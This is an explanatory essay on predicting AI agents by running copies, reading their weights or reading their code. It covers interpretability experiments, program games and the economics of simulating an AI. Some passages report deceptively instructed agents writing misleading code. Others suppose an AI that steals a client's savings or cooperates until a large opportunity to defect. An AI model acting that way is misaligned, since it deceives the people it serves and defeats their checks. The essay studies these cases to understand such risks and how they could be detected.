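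Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that knowing the cause of a behaviour gives better grounds for expecting a result to carry over to new situations. He also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, because they can test whether a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. Gao and colleagues had trained small language models with almost all their weights set to zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they found small circuits that still worked with the rest of the model disabled. But these models are inefficient to train, and A can't choose how the operator trains the mediator.

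The best recent evidence for partial tools comes from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. In Kundu's tests, 93.3 per cent of its answers to 500 mathematics problems reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. All the answers it finished were correct, but it solved only 6.7 per cent of the problems. Claude could edit the weights and test its edits on a limited number of practice problems. It lowered the scores the model gives to words such as "Wait" and raised the score of the marker that ends its reasoning. It also scaled down all the scores, which is much like raising the temperature. With the best edit, the model solved 58.1 per cent of the 500 problems, none of which Claude had seen. Scaling the scores alone accounted for a little over a quarter of the gain.

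Claude didn't need to understand how the model does mathematics to fix the fault. Kundu was replicating a study by Takehi and colleagues at MIT, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fixed the same fault differently. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern produced by two middle layers and removed it from their weights, which raised the score from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Both repairs worked, so a successful edit doesn't show that its author has found the only cause. Nor does it let anyone predict which problems the repaired model will solve.

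Which approach is better depends on the question. If A wants to know how often the mediator gets stuck, a partial tool may be enough. But to be sure that no greeting from B can win the slot, A needs to account for everything that could produce a "go". A tool that explains a quarter of the prompts isn't enough for this, because the other prompts could include exceptions.

### Predictors trained on other networks

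Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asks why researchers don't simply train one network to interpret the weights of another, instead of having people do it, since weights and architecture together fully specify a network's behaviour.

Researchers build such a predictor by collecting many trained networks, recording a property of each, such as its accuracy, and training the predictor to estimate that property from the weights. They then apply it to networks it hasn't seen. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these predictors can estimate accuracy, training settings and the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data.

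One difficulty is that many different weight files describe the same network. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the outputs, so a layer with 32 hidden units gives 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, versions of the same network. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out also leaves the outputs the same. Early predictors treated such versions as different inputs. Han and colleagues describe newer predictors that ignore the order of the units, for example by treating the network as a graph of connected points.

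Other predictors avoid the problem by running the network on chosen inputs and summarising its responses. This is closer to simulation than to reading weights, although the predictor can learn which inputs reveal the most.

Most of this work predicts one fact about a whole network, not what the network will do on a particular input. Atkinson similarly observes that much earlier research recovers training settings and test performance. An accuracy of 95 per cent is a single number, but the full dock mediator has a separate recommendation for each of 10⁴⁰ pairs of reports. A predictor that gave all of them correctly would have to compute what the mediator computes, and A can already do that by running the mediator.

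Such a predictor could still help A if A had no suitable reports to test the mediator on. But its estimate depends on the mediator resembling the networks in the training collection. The method is like sampling, but with networks instead of inputs, and it fails in a similar way if someone deliberately builds an unusual mediator. Han and colleagues also report that many predictors transfer poorly between architectures and need large collections of trained networks.

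### Giving a language model the weights

A general-purpose language model can attempt the same task without special training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers. They asked it in plain language what the networks did, how to fix them and how to write new ones.

Astra did very well, but most of the results came from one to four attempts. Kundu notes that the post gives no grading rules and no controls to show whether the model was guessing. In the replication, Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment, usually repeated each reading task three to five times, and included untrained networks. The table compares the two models on questions about what a network had learned to do, but the comparison is indirect because they read different networks.

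| What the model had to name | Astra | Claude | Claude's usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video game that a network plays | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| The shape that an image generator draws | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
| The language that a text model learned | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 | English |
| The control task that a network performs | Not tested | 13 of 40 | A task with the same number of inputs and outputs |

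Claude read each of three text models five times. One model had learned English, one Python code, and one Japanese written in Roman letters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so its five correct answers aren't evidence that it can recognise English. It estimated that the Python model used 75 to 100 different characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two. This was a useful clue, but Claude explained it away and still answered "English".

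Claude showed the same habit on the control tasks. Kundu had padded the networks with unused inputs and outputs to hide what they were for, but the padded networks happened to match the shape of the network for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. After Kundu changed the shape, Claude chose another benchmark that matched the new shape in 21 of 28 runs. It was right in all seven runs in which it mentioned that some inputs might be unused, and wrong in all the others.

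The video game networks received 128 numbers from a games console's memory, and Claude read the weights and correctly identified which of these inputs had unusually large ones. For Pong and Breakout, it also remembered which inputs store the positions of the ball and the paddle. For Ms. Pac-Man, it again found the important inputs but did not remember what they meant, and it got the game wrong every time. A mediator built for one dock would be more like the Ms. Pac-Man network, because nobody has published a guide to its inputs.

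Claude recognised all ten untrained networks, often from the range of their random starting weights. It also found components it knew how to look for, such as copying heads. These are attention heads that, when a text repeats a passage, find the first copy and help the model repeat what came next. In each of the 15 runs with text models, Claude looked for copying heads using only the middle layers and named the one that Kundu had measured. The heads it named always scored higher in Kundu's measurements than the heads it left out.

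Claude's repairs relied on memory too. Kundu gave it a network that steers a car in a valley and always pushes right, so the car never builds up enough momentum to climb out. Claude correctly diagnosed this from the weights, the game's code and one recorded attempt. All five of its edits raised the success rate from zero to at least 99.9 per cent. But each edit overrode what the network had learned, which was hard to read, with a textbook rule, "push in the direction you are moving". The edited networks are easy to predict because they follow that rule.

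A network can be too large for a language model to read its weights directly. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight takes about 2.6 tokens, so a network with 13,586 weights takes about 36,000 tokens. A language model with 8 billion weights would take about 21 billion, far too many for one prompt. For larger networks, Kundu let Claude analyse the weights with code instead of reading them line by line.

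### Recovering a complete policy

Naming the game a network plays isn't enough to predict its next move. Crayton gave a language model tasks closer to what A's agent needs, using networks small enough to check every answer exactly.

Each of these networks plays a repeated game with two actions, such as opening or closing a warehouse every morning. It has 1,218 weights and 32 hidden numbers that it carries from one round to the next. Its only inputs are the opponent's previous action and a signal that marks the first round, so anything else it remembers must be in the hidden numbers.

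A state machine describes the same behaviour more simply. It is always in one of a few states, each with its own action, and the opponent's last action determines the next state. Tit for tat, for example, needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Crayton made the networks in three ways. Some came from a program that converts a state machine directly into weights, which leaves a visible pattern. Crayton disguised others by reordering and rescaling the hidden units and adding extra ones. A third group learned to behave like a state machine through ordinary training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-sized open-weight language model, read the networks. It had to answer each question in one reply and couldn't run code.

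In the first task, the model had to give the network's action after each of 15 histories. These were the start of the game and every possible sequence of one, two or three opponent actions. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. The two failures came from the same disguised network, and in both the model gave the right actions shifted by one position. It was also right in all six replies about networks with shuffled weights, where remembering a famous strategy couldn't have helped. Crayton didn't include trained networks in this task.

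In the second task, the model had to write out the network's state machine. Crayton compared each answer with the network on all 2,046 opponent sequences up to length ten. The two agreed on every sequence in 62 of 66 replies. All 18 replies about trained networks were right, so the model didn't depend on the pattern that direct conversion leaves behind.

Agreement up to length ten doesn't rule out a difference in longer games. Crayton therefore also compared each answer with the simplest version of the machine its network was built to follow, and 61 of the 62 answers matched state for state. For a network made by direct conversion, a match is good evidence that the answer holds for games of any length. A trained network could still behave differently from its machine in a very long game, because Crayton compared the two only up to a limited length.

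The third task was to repair a network after Crayton had changed its action in one state. The model was also given each possible opponent's behavior and probability, which is enough to work out the best policy. Of its 18 replies, 4 restored the network to the best possible score, 5 correctly identified the first round in which the network goes wrong, and 2 did both. Crayton's change had altered two weights, but the typical repair changed only one. When Crayton reworded the question to avoid suggesting a single change, the typical repair changed two weights, but only 2 of 18 replies succeeded.

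Crayton's networks are far easier to read than most. ARC's 432-weight network has barely a third as many weights but proved much harder to understand, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. ARC's network works with lists of real numbers, which have endless possible values, while Crayton's networks only have to track two actions with a few states.

Running the networks would also have worked. Crayton tried a simple search that was given the number of states and could test what a network would do in chosen situations. It recovered five of eight machines with 16 tests and all eight with 256. Computer scientists also have more efficient methods. The language model's result is interesting because it needed no runs, unless the model carried them out in its own reasoning.

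### Understanding the network or executing it

The language model might have simulated the network by working through its arithmetic in words. Each of the 15 histories is either the start of the game or one action longer than another history on the list, so 15 steps of arithmetic are enough to find all the answers. Crayton calls this task simulation, and the correct list of actions doesn't show that the model knew anything about round five.

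The state machine is better evidence of understanding because it predicts rounds that nobody listed. Still, a reader can find one by running the network and comparing its hidden numbers. Suppose a network plays tit for tat, and its 32 hidden numbers are the same after the opponent cooperates once as after the opponent cooperates twice. What the network does next depends only on these numbers and the opponent's later actions, so its future behaviour must be the same in both cases. After a few more comparisons like this, the reader knows what the network will do after any sequence of the opponent's actions.

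A reader that does this has done some arithmetic, but its conclusion covers infinitely many games, so it counts as mechanistic understanding. Noticing that different histories lead to the same state matters more than whether the reader calculates.

The model's replies seem too short for it to have written out every calculation. One step of a network can take about 1,100 multiplications, and working out even a two-state machine takes about five steps, or more than 5,000 multiplications. Crayton reports that the model typically wrote several thousand tokens of reasoning before answering, which is too few to write them all out. It could have skipped weights that were zero or too small to matter, or done some of the arithmetic without writing it down, but we can't tell which from its correct answers.

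Claude's search for copying heads is a clearer case of reading a network without running it. Kundu's rules barred Claude from running any input through the network or its layers, and an audit of the code found no violations. Claude multiplied tables of weights together to work out what each head attends to and what it passes on. From this it correctly predicted which heads would find the earlier copy when Kundu ran the full models on repeated text. But predicting what one component does is much less than predicting the model's answer.

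The repair results suggest that the understanding in Crayton's experiments was limited, and that it is easier to know what a network does than which weights make it do so. The same model usually recovered a network's state machine from the weights, and it wrote the best policy as a state machine in all 20 replies when asked to. In principle, it could have compared the two machines to find the state with the wrong action. It rarely did, and even when it found the fault, it often failed to correct the weights.

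A's agent could do without the second kind of knowledge, since its task is to predict the mediator, not repair it. A recovered state machine would be very useful because it is short enough to check in every case, much as a model checker checks small policy networks. But someone would still have to verify that it matches the weights, since language models sometimes produce one that doesn't. In one reply, the model described a two-state network as a 36-state machine that was right for two rounds and wrong afterwards.

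### Agents that read each other's code

Because weights are hard to read, agents could exchange ordinary programs instead. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what such programs will do, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict from the code alone whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

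OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the test, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Most of the other models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small's accuracy, for instance, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. This is consistent with the models tracing the program round by round, but doesn't prove that they did. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict, perhaps because there is no single path to trace.

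The researchers then removed all the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies could no longer be identified from function names such as "tit for tat", but o4-mini's accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent, so helpful names are not the main reason models can read programs.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also from December 2025, argues that weights are harder to read because a network has very many of them, they have no obvious structure, and many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The paper concludes that feeding one agent's weights into another is impractical, and that agents should write their policies as code and use language models to interpret it.

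The later experiments with weights support only part of this argument. The model recovered state machines from Crayton's disguised networks, whose units had been reordered and rescaled, as often as from the undisguised ones. Reordering also seemed to make little difference to Claude, which read the weights row by row and column by column. So at least for small networks, having many equivalent versions of the same network doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Length and lack of structure probably matter more. Tit for tat takes a couple of lines of code, and a reader doesn't have to work out which of 1,218 numbers are important.

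Neither of the 2025 papers tested this by giving a model the same policy as code and as weights. Crayton did a similar test of writing policies. The language model produced the best policy in all 20 replies when it could write a state machine, in 18 when it had to list the nonzero weights, and in 13 when it had to write out all 1,218 weights. With so few replies, the exact differences are uncertain, but the model could clearly work out the right policy more often than it could express it in weights.

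Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models play against each other by writing programs. In each of ten stages, two agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds, with the same payoffs as the warehouse game. Before writing, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran, as in a program game. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive when it was useful.

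Only the deceptive agents often wrote code designed to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. After the first stage, the programs relied less on the other program's code and more on its past moves. They also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. Even so, another language model judged that only 9.9 per cent of the programs written after the first stage showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

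Readable code didn't guarantee cooperation. The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population made up entirely of either the non-deceptive type or the deceptive type was stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their payoff always took over. The stable populations only approximate program equilibria, because the simulation compared three types of agent, not every program someone could submit.

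In *Policy-Conditioned Policies*, a language model reads the opponent's program and writes the best reply it can. It then revises the reply using payoffs from trial games and automatic tests that catch programming errors. Then the other agent does the same. The paper reports that this procedure solves several simple coordination games and a game in which agents must work together to collect food. The players have mostly the same goals in these games, so the results don't show how well the method would work against a program written to mislead its reader.

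Publishing code helps most when the code contains the whole policy. If the dock mediator were a 20-line program that gives the slot to whichever firm has more fresh food, A could read the rule and predict every recommendation. If one of those lines instead sent both reports to a language model and returned its answer, A would still have to predict the language model. The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment have a similar limitation. An opponent could read an agent's program to see how the agent would play the next ten rounds, but a neural network wrote that program and could write a different one for the next stage.

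## What each route costs and when a prediction is worth buying

Running a copy of an agent takes new computation for every prediction. Finding an explanation of its weights may take far more work, but people can then use it to answer many questions. Which method takes less work overall depends on how many predictions they need. Whether either is worthwhile depends on what they would do differently with the answer.

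### The cost of a run and the cost of an explanation

For each token, a language model multiplies roughly every weight by some number and adds the result to a sum, which makes about 2 operations per weight. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2NT operations for a run of T tokens, counting both those it reads and those it writes. With 70 billion weights and 10,000 tokens, this is

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁴ = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations.

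This rule of thumb leaves out part of the cost of attention, which becomes large for very long texts.

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, because after each forward pass the software works backwards through the network to calculate how to change each weight. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the same model and 15 trillion tokens.

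Nobody has produced a full explanation of such a model, so nobody knows what one would cost. One version of ARC's matching sampling principle suggests a figure, because it lets the algorithm that builds the explanation run for at most about as long as training. ARC notes that this could double the developer's costs and calls that "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

Let F be the cost of finding the explanation, r the cost of a run and m the cost of getting one prediction from the explanation. The explanation pays for itself after

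F / (r − m)

predictions that would otherwise have needed one run each. If m is negligible and F equals the cost of training, this is 6ND/2NT, or 3D/T. The number of weights cancels out, because a larger model makes running and training more expensive in the same proportion. With the figures above, the break-even point is 4.5 billion runs.

| Assumptions | Runs needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion training tokens, 10,000 tokens per run | 4.5 billion |
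| The same, with ten times as many weights | 4.5 billion |
| 1,000 tokens per run | 45 billion |
| 1 million tokens per run | 45 million |
| Explanation costs 1 per cent of training | 45 million |
| Each prediction from the explanation costs half a run | 9 billion |

If predicting from the explanation takes as much compute as running the agent, the compute spent finding the explanation is never recovered. This could happen, because the matching sampling principle lets the estimator take as much time as the sampling it replaces. ARC expects to do much better than this on trained networks, and any saving depends on ARC being right.

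### Rare failures and shared explanations

A firm might want billions of runs if it is worried about a very rare failure. After 4.5 billion runs without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 1.5 billion. Confirming a lower rate by running the agent would take more computation than the explanation. Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it. A typical error of 10 per cent requires about 100 observed failures, so 4.5 billion runs are enough only if the rate is at least one in 45 million.

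Most users don't care about failures this rare. If 3,000 pairs of firms use the same mediator every morning, a failure that occurs once in 1.5 billion uses will happen about once in 1,400 years. But a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail this way every day or two. The rate also matters if a single failure would be catastrophic, or if someone is looking for the inputs that cause it.

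The other way to reach billions of runs is to have many users. The 3,000 pairs make about 1.1 million decisions a year, so at one run per decision they would take about 4,100 years to reach the 4.5 billion runs that would justify an explanation. But each firm has to guess the other's report. If each of the 6,000 firms tries 1,000 possible reports every morning, together they make 6 million runs a day and reach 4.5 billion in about two years. If they all shared one explanation, each firm's share would be equivalent to 750,000 runs.

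Sharing an explanation helps less when all the firms have the same question. If they all want to know how often the mediator sends "go" to both sides, one firm can make a million runs and publish the result. An explanation has the advantage when the firms' questions differ and each depends on a private report, because the firms can share the explanation without revealing their reports. Each firm would still prefer the others to pay for the explanation.

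### What existing methods cost

Some methods that use a network's internals already need much less computation than sampling. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000 in random networks, Wu and colleagues' method needed as much computation as 5,695 runs, whereas sampling would need about 6 million runs for the same accuracy. However, these networks were untrained, so nobody had to find an explanation first.

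Published figures for trained networks often leave out the work of understanding the network. For example, the four-million-fold reduction in computation from Gross and colleagues' proof includes only the computation for the proof, not the work of discovering how the networks attend to larger numbers.

Tools that give only partial answers can take little enough computation to be practical even for large models. Haselhorst and colleagues' search for hidden behaviour trains a public model to imitate the suspect one on about 10,000 prompts. If both models are the same size, the prompts average 1,000 tokens and the training goes through them once, this takes about as much computation as 4,000 runs of 10,000 tokens. The search gives clues about where to look, but it doesn't predict what the model will do on every input.

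Using a language model to process a network's weights can take far more computation than running the network. A language model with 70 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations just to process the 36,000 tokens of Kundu's network, which has 13,586 weights. One pass through Kundu's network takes about 27,000 operations, so the same computation would be enough for about 185 billion passes.

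### Why an agent can't fully simulate its equal

Suppose both firms' agents have 70 billion weights and can each use up to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per decision. If B's agent uses all of its operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, A's agent needs all of its own to simulate B's agent in full. A's agent then has none left to construct B's input or decide what to do with the result. Trying 1,000 possible inputs would take 1,000 times as many operations as A's agent can use.

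Giving A and B larger budgets doesn't help if each uses its budget to simulate the other. A program that runs another to the end and then does anything else takes longer than the one it runs. A's and B's programs can't each take longer than the other, so they can't both do this. Oesterheld's program avoids the problem by sometimes acting without simulating.

The agent also can't save computation by working through B's arithmetic in its own reasoning. If it wrote out each multiplication in ten tokens, simulating one token of B's answer would take about 10²³ operations, 700 billion times as many as running B's network directly.

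A's agent can do better if it has more time or hardware than B's, or if it accepts an incomplete simulation. With a tenth of its compute, it could run the first 1,000 tokens of B's reasoning, or run a model a tenth of the size that imitates B. Both would be less accurate than a full simulation. For agents of equal size, the most useful explanation would predict the answer with far fewer operations than B's agent needs to produce it.

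### When programs pay for their running time

Most work on program games doesn't penalize computation. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps their program takes and δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never outputs an action gets zero. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the technology of the time.

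At that δ, a program that takes a million steps loses a millionth of its payoff. Comparing two files of 70 billion weights, at one step per weight, would reduce the payoff by about 7 per cent. Simulating a 10,000-token run would multiply it by e⁻¹⁴⁰⁰, leaving practically nothing. For the simulation to reduce the payoff by only 1 per cent, δ would have to be about 1 − 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Fortnow's programs therefore use simulation only as a threat. Each compares the other's text with the text it expects. If they match, it plays its part in an agreed plan. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and chooses the reply that gives the other player the lowest payoff. When both players submit the expected programs, neither program runs a simulation, so the threat takes almost no computation.

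The plan can include joint random choices, like the mediator's. As in Cooper and colleagues' method, the programs combine random strings from both players' texts, so neither player can bias the choice alone. Both programs see the whole draw. That would ruin the mediator's advice in the busy-week game, but it does no harm here, because a program written to exploit the draw would have a different text and trigger the punishment.

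Fortnow proves that programs of this kind can get arbitrarily close to any payoffs the players could produce together, if each player gets at least its worst punishment payoff and δ is close enough to 1. The theorem covers two-player games without negative payoffs in which each player can get more than its punishment payoff in at least one outcome.

Under this last condition, even a tiny loss can matter. In one of Fortnow's examples, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 and can never get more. Reading the other program would take time and reduce this payoff to slightly below 1, so the player acts immediately without reading it. The other player knows this and has no reason to keep to an agreement that depends on its program being read.

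The threat of simulation also produces an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. Two players each name a whole number. The player with the higher number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. Ordinarily, each could always do better by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's equilibrium, both players submit the same program, which names 1 if the other player's program has the same text. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and names a number one higher. A player who submits a different program therefore either loses or has a program that runs forever, while two players who both submit Fortnow's program each get just under 50.

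Fortnow also applies the idea to chess, with 100 points for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Searching every possible game would take so long that the discounted payoff would be lower than the 1 point for resigning at once. A sensible program would search a few moves ahead and stop when the delay from searching further is likely to lower its payoff more than a better move would raise it. Fortnow doesn't prove that this is the equilibrium, but the same reasoning applies to any prediction that improves with more computation.

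### What a prediction is worth

A prediction is worth nothing to someone who would do the same thing regardless. In the busy-week game at the dock, when A receives "dare", it already knows that B will yield, so it would gain nothing by running a copy of the mediator. When A receives "yield", obeying gives it an average of 4. If A knew B's recommendation, it could dare when B yields and get 7, and otherwise yield and get 2, for an average of 4.5. So A should give up at most 0.5 for the prediction, and only on mornings when it receives "yield".

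This assumes that B doesn't react to being predicted. In 2023, Kovařík and colleagues analysed what happens when it does. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering hiring an AI from a company called Bobble to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble could instruct it to defect and take all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and find out exactly what it will do. She then trusts it only if it will cooperate.

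The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing.

In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice has to randomise between simulating the AI and trusting it blindly, and the AI has to randomise between cooperating and defecting. If the AI always cooperated, Alice could save the $7,000 cost of simulation by always trusting it, but then Bobble would defect.

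Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose that she otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 if the AI cooperates. If the AI defects, Bobble gets 150 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. Bobble is willing to randomise only if the two options are equally good:

25 = 150(1 − s), so s = 5/6.

Now let *q* be the probability that the AI defects and *c* the simulation fee in thousands of dollars. Alice must find blind trust and simulation equally good:

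25(1 − q) − 100q = 25(1 − q) − c, so q = c/100.

At a fee of 7, the AI defects 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. In about one in 86 dealings, Alice trusts blindly while the AI defects, and she loses her savings.

### Why a cheaper simulation isn't used more often

The fee doesn't appear in the equation for *s* because Alice's simulation rate has to balance Bobble's incentives, which depend on what Bobble can steal and not on what Alice pays. A lower fee makes Bobble defect less often, but Alice still simulates five times out of six.

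| Fee | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 5/6 | 0 | 25 |

Alice's average gain is 25 − 1.25c, which falls to zero when the fee c is 20. At higher fees, she would rather walk out, so this equilibrium no longer exists.

The same limit follows from the value of information, which is how much more Alice would get on average if she knew what the AI would do before choosing. If the AI defects less than 20 per cent of the time, she would otherwise trust it, so the information is worth 100*q* thousand dollars. If it defects more often, she would otherwise walk out, so the information is worth 25(1 − *q*) thousand dollars. Both values are $20,000 when *q* is 20 per cent, and the value is lower at every other rate. Simulation is therefore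 never worth more than $20,000 to Alice, however uncertain she is about the AI. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if a player simulates some of the time but not always, the value of the information must equal the fee.

The bad equilibrium persists even when Alice can simulate the AI. If the fee is 7 and she expects the AI to defect at least 72 per cent of the time, she would find a cooperative AI too rarely to justify the fee. She walks out without simulating, and Bobble has no reason to change.

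Bobble gains from making its AI easy enough to simulate that the fee falls below $20,000, but reducing the fee further doesn't increase its average gain. Alice gains $1,250 for every $1,000 taken off the fee, because she pays less and also faces fewer defections. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues point out that the AI's owner may be able to influence the fee, by making the AI easier to analyse or by deliberately obscuring how it works. Even if the owner paid for the simulation, it would probably not be free for Alice, because she would be tempted to do a less careful analysis and keep some of the money.

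### When simulation helps and when it harms

The 2023 paper proves that simulation with a low enough fee can help both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle. The test is a variant of the game in which the player who can be simulated must commit to an action that the other sees before choosing. If both players would do better in this variant than in any equilibrium of the original game, a low enough fee creates an equilibrium with simulation that is also better for both. The theorem needs a technical condition about ties and assumes that simulation reveals the exact action. If simulation reveals only the probability of each action, Alice and Bobble gain nothing from it.

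When one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation never hurts the simulator and never helps the simulated player. For example, suppose each player picks a number, and the simulated player pays the simulator 1 if the numbers match and receives 1 if they don't. If predictions were free, the simulator would win every time.

Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, even when it is free and voluntary. In the following game from the 2023 paper, A can simulate B, and A's payoff is listed first.

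| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, B always prefers left, so A plays down and gets 2. If B expects A to simulate, B knows A will answer left with down, which gives B 1, and right with up, which gives B 2. B therefore plays right, and A gets only 1. A can't improve on this by giving up simulation, because 1 is the most it can get when B plays right. Free simulation adds this equilibrium to the original one, and if someone pays A to simulate, the original one disappears.

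In the 2023 version of the password example, doing business together gives each player 100. The simulator can instead try to steal by guessing the other player's four-letter password, which gives it 200 if it is right and −999 if it is wrong. A blind guess has one chance in 456,976 of being right, so nobody would make one. But if predicting the password costs less than 100, theft is more profitable than business, so the business never starts and both players lose the 100 they would have earned.

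Some games work best when simulation is possible but not cheap. Suppose that Bob can offer Alice either the business with the password or an unfair guessing game in which she loses about 150 unless she simulates. Alice walks out if simulation is impossible, because Bob would choose the unfair game, and Bob walks out if it is free, because Alice would steal the password. A fee of 101 is worth paying to avoid the unfair game but is slightly more than she could gain from the theft. In equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob nearly always offers the business. She averages about 100 and he averages 75.

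It is therefore worth analysing a game before making an agent easier to predict. No known method analyses all games efficiently, but Kovařík and colleagues prove that if no two payoffs coincide by accident and simulation takes few resources, all the equilibria can be found in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

### Buying one explanation for many dealings

Suppose Alice could instead buy an explanation of Bobble's AI that shows what it will do in every future dealing. The results on simulation fees apply to analysing an agent's code as well as to running a copy. Kovařík and colleagues leave games with several stages to future work, so what follows is an inference from the case of a single dealing.

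The explanation changes Bobble's incentives most if Bobble knows that Alice has it. Alice has already paid for it, so she is no longer tempted to save money by trusting Bobble blindly. Bobble then gets nothing by defecting, so it cooperates every time, and each of them gains $25,000 per dealing. For Alice, that is $8,750 more than when she can buy a $7,000 simulation each time, so she should prefer the explanation if it costs less than $8,750 for each dealing it covers.

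If Bobble can't see whether Alice has bought the explanation, she is again tempted to save money by not buying it. In the simplest case, the AI does the same thing in all *n* dealings and Alice learns the results only at the end. Every payoff is then *n* times as large, so a price of F thousand dollars has the same effect as a fee of F/n thousand dollars in a single dealing. In equilibrium, the AI defects with probability F/(100n), and Alice buys the explanation with probability 5/6. This equilibrium disappears if the explanation costs more than $20,000 per dealing.

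Suppose that 10¹⁸ operations cost a dollar. An explanation that takes as much computation as training our 70-billion-weight model would then cost $6.3 million. It would have to cover at least 315 dealings to stay within the limit of $20,000 per dealing, and 900 to match the $7,000 fee. A 10,000-token run, by contrast, would cost about 0.14 cents. If running a copy answered Alice's question, she would have no reason to buy the explanation. The $7,000 in the example pays for a programmer, and most of the cost of a good simulation may likewise come from the work of rebuilding the agent and its inputs.

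The explanation is more useful when Alice can't construct the inputs in advance, or when the AI might recognise a simulation. It could also reveal an AI that cooperates while waiting for a good opportunity to defect, such as being entrusted with an unusually large sum. If Alice judged that AI only by its past behaviour, she would trust it most just before it defected. The explanation adds less in ordinary dealings where she quickly notices a theft and can leave, because the prospect of losing her business already gives Bobble some reason to cooperate.

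Bobble can also make the explanation worthless by retraining the AI. If it retrains every 100 dealings, a $6.3 million explanation costs at least $63,000 per dealing. Alice would then need a cheaper way to update the explanation, or a contract that keeps the weights fixed.

If 1,000 clients each dealt once with the same AI, they could split the cost of a $6.3 million explanation and pay $6,300 each. But if the explanation became public, each client would benefit whether or not they had paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Bobble might pay for it instead, though the clients would still need a way to check it. Bobble gains $25,000 from each client who would otherwise have walked out, so it would recover the cost after 252 of them.
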